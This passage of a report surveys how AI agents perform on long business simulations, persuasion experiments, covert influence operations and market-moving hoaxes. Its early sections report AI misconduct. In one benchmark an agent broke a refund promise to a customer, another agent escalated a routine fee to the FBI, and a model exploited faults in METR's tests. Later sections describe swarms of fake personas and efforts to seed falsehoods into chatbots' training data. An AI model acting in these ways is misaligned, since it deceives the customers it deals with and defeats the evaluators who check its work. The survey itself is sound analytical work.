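Running a business tests whether an agent can keep to a plan over months. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each decision was easy, but the agent had to make a great many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with about $840 for a person who tried the task once.

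Every model broke down in some runs. Agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

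Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. These agents kept their businesses going, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the test rewarded this dishonesty.

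The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent achieved this on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

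In about a year, agents have gone from failing almost every project to completing a large minority of them. But each project ends in a product that somebody can inspect and compare with a professional's, whereas a campaign's result depends on the decisions of other people, who may have plans of their own.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero (2022) played 40 games online against people who didn't know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

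Cicero paired a language model with a separate planning program, so it was not a general-purpose model. The planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games and found that Cicero won mainly through tactics, while people were better than Cicero at persuasion and deception. Cicero showed that software could win a game that involves negotiation, but not that a language model could work out what another player believed and plan around it.

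### Planning around what someone knows and wants

"Theory of mind" is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, could use this ability to plan. In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four.

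The researchers arranged the facts so that a persuader who reveals all of them will fail. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C. Two of the facts the target lacks, such as that A speeds up development and C makes AI less safe, would move the target to A. Revealing the other two as well would make B look even better than A. The persuader must therefore find out what the target knows and values, reveal the two useful facts and withhold the other two.

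Guessing seldom works. If a persuader picks a fact at random n times, with repeats allowed, the chance of revealing both useful facts and neither harmful one is:

P = (7ⁿ − 2 × 6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) ÷ 9ⁿ

There are 7ⁿ sequences that avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting 2 × 6ⁿ removes those that also miss one of the useful facts. Sequences that miss both useful facts are subtracted twice, so adding 5ⁿ corrects for this. The chance is highest at six picks, at only 7.5 per cent.

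In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the others it had to ask. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. The second experiment replaced the bot with people told to hold particular values, and the third let people use their own. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

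| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was very good at choosing which facts to reveal when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. In this hidden condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3, often including facts it needed to withhold.

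With human targets, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when the information was visible. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 still asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game, while revealing an average of 4.4 facts.

Moore and colleagues checked how the bot would have reacted to the facts the human targets heard. In that same condition, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of people, but the same facts would have persuaded the bot only 2 per cent of the time. People often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, people could also choose the one o3 wanted as a favour, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. o3 could also try to change what people valued, as when it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

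Being persuaded didn't harm the targets in the second experiment. They almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same facts, and in 19 per cent of games they made a better one. Some of o3's success therefore came from ordinary cooperation, since some games had an outcome that suited both players.

The results with human targets come from small samples. The 94 per cent represents 17 of 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in the third experiment because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values. The experiments also don't prove that o3 lacks a theory of mind. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failure against the bot could reflect weak planning or memory, or difficulty with an unhelpful partner. Newer models may do better.

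Still, the findings fit earlier evidence that models persuade largely through the number of claims they make, and that personal data adds little. An agent can apparently persuade ordinary, cooperative people without a detailed plan for each one. It would more likely need such a plan for someone guarded, such as a journalist checking a story or a bank employee who suspects fraud. One such person can end a covert campaign, even if the agent persuades most other people.

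### Slow and ambiguous feedback

Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check each answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Models therefore get much less practice at judging whether a strategy is working than at fixing code.

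An agent running a campaign has the same problem. Suppose it is testing whether a new letter raises vaccination from 40 to 42 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it must send each version to about 9,500 people and wait to see whether they visit a clinic. If that takes three weeks, a six-week drive leaves time for one revision. A programming agent can run its tests hundreds of times in an afternoon. In terms of the table of compounding errors, the programming agent might catch 90 per cent of its mistakes and the campaigning agent half of them or fewer.

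The agent could use a faster measure, such as clicks or shares, but then it may improve the measure without achieving the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when it exploited faults in METR's tests. A campaigning agent could do it by writing outrageous posts that people share but don't believe. METR's reviewers caught the cheating because they knew what a proper solution looked like, whereas a campaign manager may have only the numbers the agent was trying to raise.

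METR's tasks are also self-contained, and METR (2026) points out that none involves a back-and-forth with a human, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. A long horizon on these tasks therefore gives little information about how an agent would handle a supplier who stops replying or a volunteer who quits.

Models do worse at ordinary office work than the horizons suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as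 long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other test scores and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

The gap may be closing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that can't be checked automatically, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI's 46 per cent was also double its March figure.

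Someone can run a campaign with agents that still lack good judgement by choosing the goal, deciding each week what seems to be working, and giving the agents short tasks in between, such as finding contacts, drafting posts or managing a group of AI accounts. Simulated respondents can give quick, if exaggerated, feedback on drafts. This requires agents that can reliably complete tasks that would take a person an hour or two, which the best public models could already do in early 2026, at least on software tasks.

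## What AI has changed in influence operations

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. These operations used to need many people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes how a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 US campaign, reaching an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. But on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

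Operators have used AI to study audiences, choose narratives, make content, run false accounts, get the content seen and measure the results. AI has made content much cheaper to produce, but finding an audience is still hard.

### Six operations that used ChatGPT

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which can read what operators typed into ChatGPT before it banned them. The table covers six operations linked to China or Russia, taken from three OpenAI reports published in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

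| Operation | Likely actor | Main basis for attribution | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement | The user's own status reports, which matched rare hashtags and a website from an earlier operation | Not rated |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | A private Chinese firm with provincial government clients | Prompts in Chinese and work reports uploaded to ChatGPT | 1 |
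| "Tech and Tariffs" | People in China, employer unknown | Prompts in Chinese that used police terminology | 1 |
| "Fish Food" | People linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | ChatGPT text that appeared on Rybar's own channels | Top of 3 |
| "No Bell" | Someone in Russia | A lead from Meta and instructions in Russian from a manager | Low 4 |
| International Burke Institute | People in Russia | Prompts in Russian and requests to hide signs of it | Low 3 |

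The ratings use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Content in category 1 stays on one platform, content in category 3 has spread across several, and content in category 4 has reached mainstream media. The scale doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the content. "No Bell" has the highest rating because African news websites ran its articles, although its largest known Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

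The attributions also vary in strength. A user's language can suggest where they come from but not who pays them, and OpenAI could not establish who employed the "Tech and Tariffs" users. The evidence on "cyber special operations" is stronger, because investigators found an unusual hashtag from the user's reports on accounts created at the right time, but OpenAI could not confirm everything the user claimed.

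### Audiences and narratives

Operators have used models to watch people as well as write to them. The "Tech and Tariffs" users asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team had ChatGPT polish a report on how Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertisements and recommendations could help them reach new audiences.

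This is still far from predicting how an audience will respond. OpenAI's reports don't describe anyone testing drafts on simulated respondents, though an operator could do that on an open model without OpenAI knowing.

People also still decided what the campaigns would say. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a list of attacks, such as accusing her of far-right leanings and sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead. In the June cases, ChatGPT also refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but it produced many of the other posts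 the operators wanted.

The "Data Center Bandwagon" team used an existing grievance. They posed as Americans, complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices. A filter for false claims would have missed much of this, because the main deception was about who was speaking.

### Making content

AI has helped influence operations most to produce content. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. The website belonged to a Russian operation and posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word from other sites. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change to about 20 September because some published articles included the model's notes on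 its instructions, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light.

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase. They also used AI to score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to decide which to rewrite.

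Rewriting articles with AI gave the site more sources to choose from. When it copied articles, it needed ones that already had the right slant, so it relied on outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. With AI, it could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant itself.

Wack and colleagues measured the breadth of topics by calculating each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that a statistical model assigns to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one that covers several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the site covered more subjects, but strictly it shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site could publish on 28 subjects and still score zero if each article covered only one.

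The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore increased output without a detectable loss of persuasiveness, although GPT-3 is now a very old model and the participants were paid to read.

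Most of these articles were meant to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story. One such story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. AI made the filler articles easier to produce, but a single well-chosen false story did more to spread the operation's message.

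Influence operations don't always need AI to disguise themselves. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that was favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute attributed one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the site.

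AI is particularly useful to operators who write in a foreign language. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) explains that Chinese firms have lacked staff with the language skills to manipulate opinion abroad, and that generative AI may ease this shortage. The quality of the writing is still uneven. One Telegram channel in the Burke Institute network posed as American but promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which readers often treat as a sign of AI. In one article on a Ghanaian website, somebody had deleted the em dashes, which left the text garbled.

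### Running false accounts

A fake account needs a plausible owner and a history. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and their plans included backup accounts and posts about daily life. Russian operators had already used AI on a larger scale. In 2024, according to VOA, the US Department of Justice disrupted a network of 968 X accounts that Russians had created and run with AI, many of them posing as Americans. Russia denied any connection.

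Even with AI's help, the work takes many people. One of the Chinese user's reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Platforms also sometimes remove accounts quickly. By the user's own count, the campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe similar difficulties. GoLaxy grew out of a state research institute and sells systems for monitoring public opinion. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the leak runs to 399 pages. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University discovered the documents. They conclude in the university's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* that GoLaxy apparently ran AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and built profiles of thousands of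 American political figures.

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy was building and hoped to sell, but weaker evidence of what it did. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy* lists an allegation that the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's National Security Law. If true, this is evidence of large-scale monitoring more than two years before ChatGPT, but not of persuasion by modern AI. The New York Times, in a report excerpted by the database, found it unclear how effective the campaigns were or whether the technology could do all that GoLaxy promised.

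GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or doing any work related to elections or Hong Kong, and called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". It said its products relied mainly on open data. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work for the Chinese government from its website. Defense One (2025) adds that the documents indicate work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

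Benson argues that cost, scale and labour used to limit propaganda and that the GoLaxy discovery shows these limits no longer apply. The documents do not fully support this claim. According to Ohlberg, they suggest that the company was short of money and had trouble creating false identities on Facebook. Researchers who examined its accounts found them at an early stage of development, and its fully autonomous systems seem to have been mostly in testing. Each false person posted from one device, with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, which makes the accounts harder to detect but more expensive to multiply.

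### Getting the content seen

The "Fish Food" case is close to a natural experiment on what makes a post succeed. The operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Differences in the tweets' wording may have had some effect, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that the size of the account mattered more than the use of AI.

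Most operators did not have an account with a large following. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. In the campaign against Takaichi, no YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The Burke Institute network did better on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

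Influence operations do better when they use an audience that someone else has built. The "No Bell" operation placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, emails its own fakes to fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Reader Supported News) describes this as a way to get the content posted, since even a debunking shows it to new people.

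View counts can miss people who hear a planted story second-hand. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that only about 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most common source of news in 38 African countries surveyed. But the people online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who may repeat a planted story to listeners who never see the original, or mistake a crowd of false accounts for national opinion.

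### A fake video and the chatbots that repeated it

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexually assaulting him when he was Talarico's pupil. The accusation was false. The former pupil whose name and pictures the account had used told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never mistreated him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A detection tool rated the two clips in the post 99.1 and 99.8 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and the lip movements did not fully match the sound.

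According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz in the previous election. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a newsletter article by Shalev (2026), reports that someone created the X account in September and waited a month to use it. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. If Shalev is right, a fairly crude fake spread widely because a large account passed it on.

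The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the allegation. A day is too short to retrain a model, so the tools had probably found the claim by searching the web. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes such failures to a "data void", a period in which false reports are available but reliable ones don't yet exist. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 intended to influence chatbots or only benefited from their mistake.

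A slower method would be to fill the web with falsehoods in the hope that developers will train models on them, a tactic sometimes called "LLM grooming". In their paper on swarms, Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its design suggests that the operators are writing for machines, but doesn't show that any model has learned their claims.

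Chatbots cope better with older falsehoods. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that appear above those results did so more often still. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

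Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported an earlier NewsGuard test in which ten chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods 32 per cent of the time. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't show how much chatbots have improved. The July test also used stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, whereas the Talarico video was less than a day old. A chatbot can do well on fact-checked stories but badly on new ones, and an operator who releases a fake while people are voting may need it to work for only a day.

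### Measuring results

Operators often measure their work by how much they post. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, the instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. OpenAI thought the operation seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than achieve it. The appearance may be enough for a contractor whose client pays for activity.

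Operators used AI to help with administrative work. The Chinese user had ChatGPT polish status reports, and a Burke Institute operator repeatedly asked it to summarise what the network's Telegram channels were doing. But OpenAI doesn't describe any operator using a control group to find out whether anyone had changed their mind.

Views are also a poor measure of harassment, which may need to reach only its target. Harassment can persuade nobody and still do serious harm if it frightens a critic into silence. The Chinese user's reports described a fake obituary for a living dissident, thousands of false complaints against another's account, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a third. According to the reports, some targets posted less or gave up altogether. OpenAI could not verify all of this, and three of the targeted accounts were still active in November 2025.

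### The swarm argument

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, warn of a more ambitious kind of operation than any of these cases. The staff of the Internet Research Agency could write only so much and test only so many versions, but AI agents would not have these limits. One operator could run thousands of fake personas that join online communities, remember past conversations and agree with one another in different words.

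The main danger, on this view, is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and many independent opinions are better evidence than one opinion repeated many times. A swarm would make messages from a single operator look like the independent opinions of many people. In the threshold models described earlier, the swarm could supply the first few adopters that a cascade needs.

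The paper defines a malicious swarm by five features, and the cases above contain only some of them.

| Feature of a swarm | What investigators have observed |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Operators planned long-lived false identities, but people seem to have managed them |
| Coordination in varied words | Different accounts posted tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt |
| Adaptation in real time | Not observed; the campaign against Takaichi took weeks to correct an unnatural Japanese hashtag |
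| Little human oversight | Not observed; the Chinese effort employed hundreds of people |
| Use of several platforms | Common; the Burke Institute's operators posted on five |

In their later study of Africa, published in October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues write that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with the people supplying local knowledge and credibility. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from false identities that a person manages centrally. OpenAI's cases are of these simpler types.

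The *Science* paper's least convincing suggestion is that swarms may run millions of small experiments and quickly spread the winning messages. Detecting a small improvement takes a large audience. If 1 per cent of the people who see a post share it, and a better version would raise this to 1.2 per cent, an operator would need to show each version to about 43,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. An operation whose most popular cartoon has 108 views can't learn much this way, however fast its software is. A swarm that already had a large following could, so this ability would help successful operators more than struggling ones.

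### Old methods or a new kind of operation

The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) argues that operators linked to China are using AI to refine tactics they already had. In one case, they had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about defeating the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming the game faced a widespread backlash. People could have done the same thing more slowly. Most of the cases above also show AI refining existing tactics.

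The low cost of automated conversation is the best reason to expect a bigger change. A conversation is initially more persuasive than a single message, and a model can hold one for a few cents. Human persuaders took around 14 minutes per conversation in the experiments described earlier. At that rate, people holding one conversation at a time would need about 23,000 hours of work to hold 100,000 conversations. A staff of 400 could finish in under eight working days, but a group of three would need about four years. Automated conversation would therefore help small groups more than states, which could already afford the labour.

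However, the political cases include almost no long conversations. The Burke Institute's operators replied to people on Substack, but typically asked them to follow the institute's channel. Romance scammers have gone further and use chatbots to talk to their targets. Very few people accept an open political campaign's invitation to talk, and a covert campaign would also face this problem.

So far, AI has mostly made old methods faster and cheaper, especially in foreign languages. The closest thing to a new method is planting falsehoods for chatbots to repeat, because people receive them as answers to their own questions and the operator doesn't have to find an audience. Even this has a precedent, since search engines in the 2010s returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with few reliable sources.

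This judgement is based on detected operations, and a laboratory sees only the misuse of its own models. The material against Takaichi that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open models whose use no laboratory can monitor. The "No Bell" user switched between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so each company alone would have seen only part of the operation.

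OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and has a stake in some of them. One of the June operations was connected to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI's security, and the other campaigned against the data centres its business depends on. OpenAI still reported that neither had much reach, which makes its account more credible. A swarm that could pass for thousands of unrelated people would be the hardest operation for any laboratory to notice, particularly if it ran on open models. Social media platforms have a better chance of finding one because they can see how accounts behave together, whichever model wrote the posts.

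## Economic manipulation

People who manipulate markets or defraud strangers can judge their success by the money they make, while operators of influence campaigns often can't tell whether they have changed anyone's mind. AI could help market manipulators and fraudsters in four ways, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Route | How it pays or does damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
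| False news about an asset | Someone trades before the news appears, then trades back at the distorted price | Real cases, some involving AI, with small or no known profits |
| Rumours about a bank | Depositors withdraw, and anyone who has bet against the bank's shares gains | A survey of what people say they would do, and no known case |
| Persuading buyers or fraud victims | People pay for things they don't need or that don't exist | Many real scams that use AI, with losses that are hard to verify |
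| Agents that set prices or trade | Competing agents stop undercutting one another, and customers or other investors pay | Simulations |

### Two false reports that moved American shares

On 22 May 2023, soon after the US stock market opened, Twitter accounts spread a picture of black smoke beside an office building and claimed it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. According to an Associated Press fact check carried by the Dumas Clarion, the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers. An account whose blue tick falsely suggested a link with Bloomberg News also shared the claim.

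The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3 per cent, while gold and US government bonds rose briefly. The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) reports that the dip lasted ten minutes. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) puts the fall at 0.15 per cent and says the index was up for the day again by 10.11 a.m. The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10.30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If both times are right, prices recovered before the denial, perhaps because traders had found no other reports of a blast.

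The picture was probably AI-generated. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the grass merged into the concrete and the windows did not match the Pentagon's. The earliest post the news agency AFP found came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the picture's original source was unknown (The New Arab). It is therefore unclear whether its maker wanted to move the market. A trader who had bet $1 million on a fall and closed the bet at the market's lowest point would have made about $3,000 before costs.

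A false report on 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Shares had been falling for days because President Trump had announced tariffs on imports. In a television interview, his adviser Kevin Hassett was noncommittal about a possible 90-day pause. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) reconstructs what happened next.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.30 | Hassett says that the president will decide |
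| 10.09 | Share prices start to rise |
| 10.11 | An X account with about 700 followers posts that, according to Hassett, Trump is considering a pause |
| 10.13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same words |
| 10.14 | A markets website warns that the source is unclear; CNBC repeats the claim at about the same time |
| 10.33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story "fake news" |
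| 10.38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

Confusion over a false report of a tariff pause lasted less than half an hour. The S&P 500 share index rose by more than 7 per cent and then lost nearly all of the gain (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). The Dow Jones Industrial Average went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629 (Associated Press, 2025, *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*). An estimated $2.4 trillion in value appeared and vanished (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*).

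None of these accounts attributes the false sentence to AI, and Czopek could not establish where it came from. Prices began to rise two minutes before the first post that Czopek found, and people took the rise, which the rumour had apparently caused, as evidence that the rumour was true. The people behind "Walter Bloomberg" told the Wall Street Journal that they had judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving, and CNBC repeated it while trying to explain the rally.

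Automated trading may make such swings faster. After the Pentagon hoax, Adam Kobeissi, editor of a markets newsletter, told the Associated Press that trading programs turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Software may therefore play a larger part in reacting to false news than in writing it.

Hoaxes also moved markets before generative AI existed. Jones recalls that in 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the Dow fell by almost 150 points. In 2015 a fake story in the style of Bloomberg News claimed that Twitter had received a $31 billion takeover offer, and Twitter's shares rose by more than 8 per cent. Both hoaxes appeared to come from a news organisation that traders trusted. As in influence operations, the apparent source of a false story seems to matter more than the tool used to make it.

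### Smaller targets

Thousands of professionals watch the S&P 500, but far fewer watch a small oil company or the price of an industrial chemical. Several newer cases involve less-watched targets like these.

In November 2026 a London court gave Christopher Woolcott a suspended two-year prison sentence for inventing a £154 million takeover bid for the oil and gas company Touchstone Exploration, according to *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that Woolcott had bought almost £70,000 of Touchstone shares in his own name and those of his wife and son. His invented bidder offered about twice the company's market value, so news of the bid could have doubled his money.

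He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance". His forgeries included a letter from HSBC showing £217 million in an account and another from a solicitor who did not exist. He met Touchstone's chief executive at a London hotel, where he put on a Boston accent and pressed for a public announcement. But the chief executive thought the offer too good to be true, and the company never announced it. The FCA then linked the phone numbers of three invented people to a single handset.

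ChatGPT made the paperwork easier, but the plan still depended on convincing one experienced and suspicious person. The FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* shows that Woolcott stood to gain only if the bid reached the market, so the case is evidence of attempted manipulation, not of an effect on prices.

金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how Sun Zheyuan, a Chinese trader, used AI in November 2023 to write 17 false articles about a producer of soda ash, a raw material for glass. In four he claimed that a boiler failure would halt production for at least six months, and in 13 that an earthquake had damaged the factory. He traded soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, during the same period and made 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000). The regulator in Sichuan confiscated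 the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan.

The articles probably did not earn him this money. They had 8,794 views by the day after publication, a small audience for a national futures market. Sun argued that his profit did not come from the false information. The regulator rejected this, but it counted everything he made from futures while he was spreading the stories. That is a reasonable rule for a penalty, but it doesn't measure how far the stories moved the price.

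Other people publish false market news to attract readers rather than to move prices. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes a man who had AI write an article of about 3,000 characters with invented rules on share trading and tax. Police concluded that he wanted income from web traffic. In another Chinese case, regulators fined two people 200,000 and 250,000 yuan for false articles about a company's chip orders, although each had gained less than 200 yuan. Investors can lose money on such articles even when the author owns no shares, and an investigator who looks only for suspicious trades will not find that author.

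### Rumours about banks

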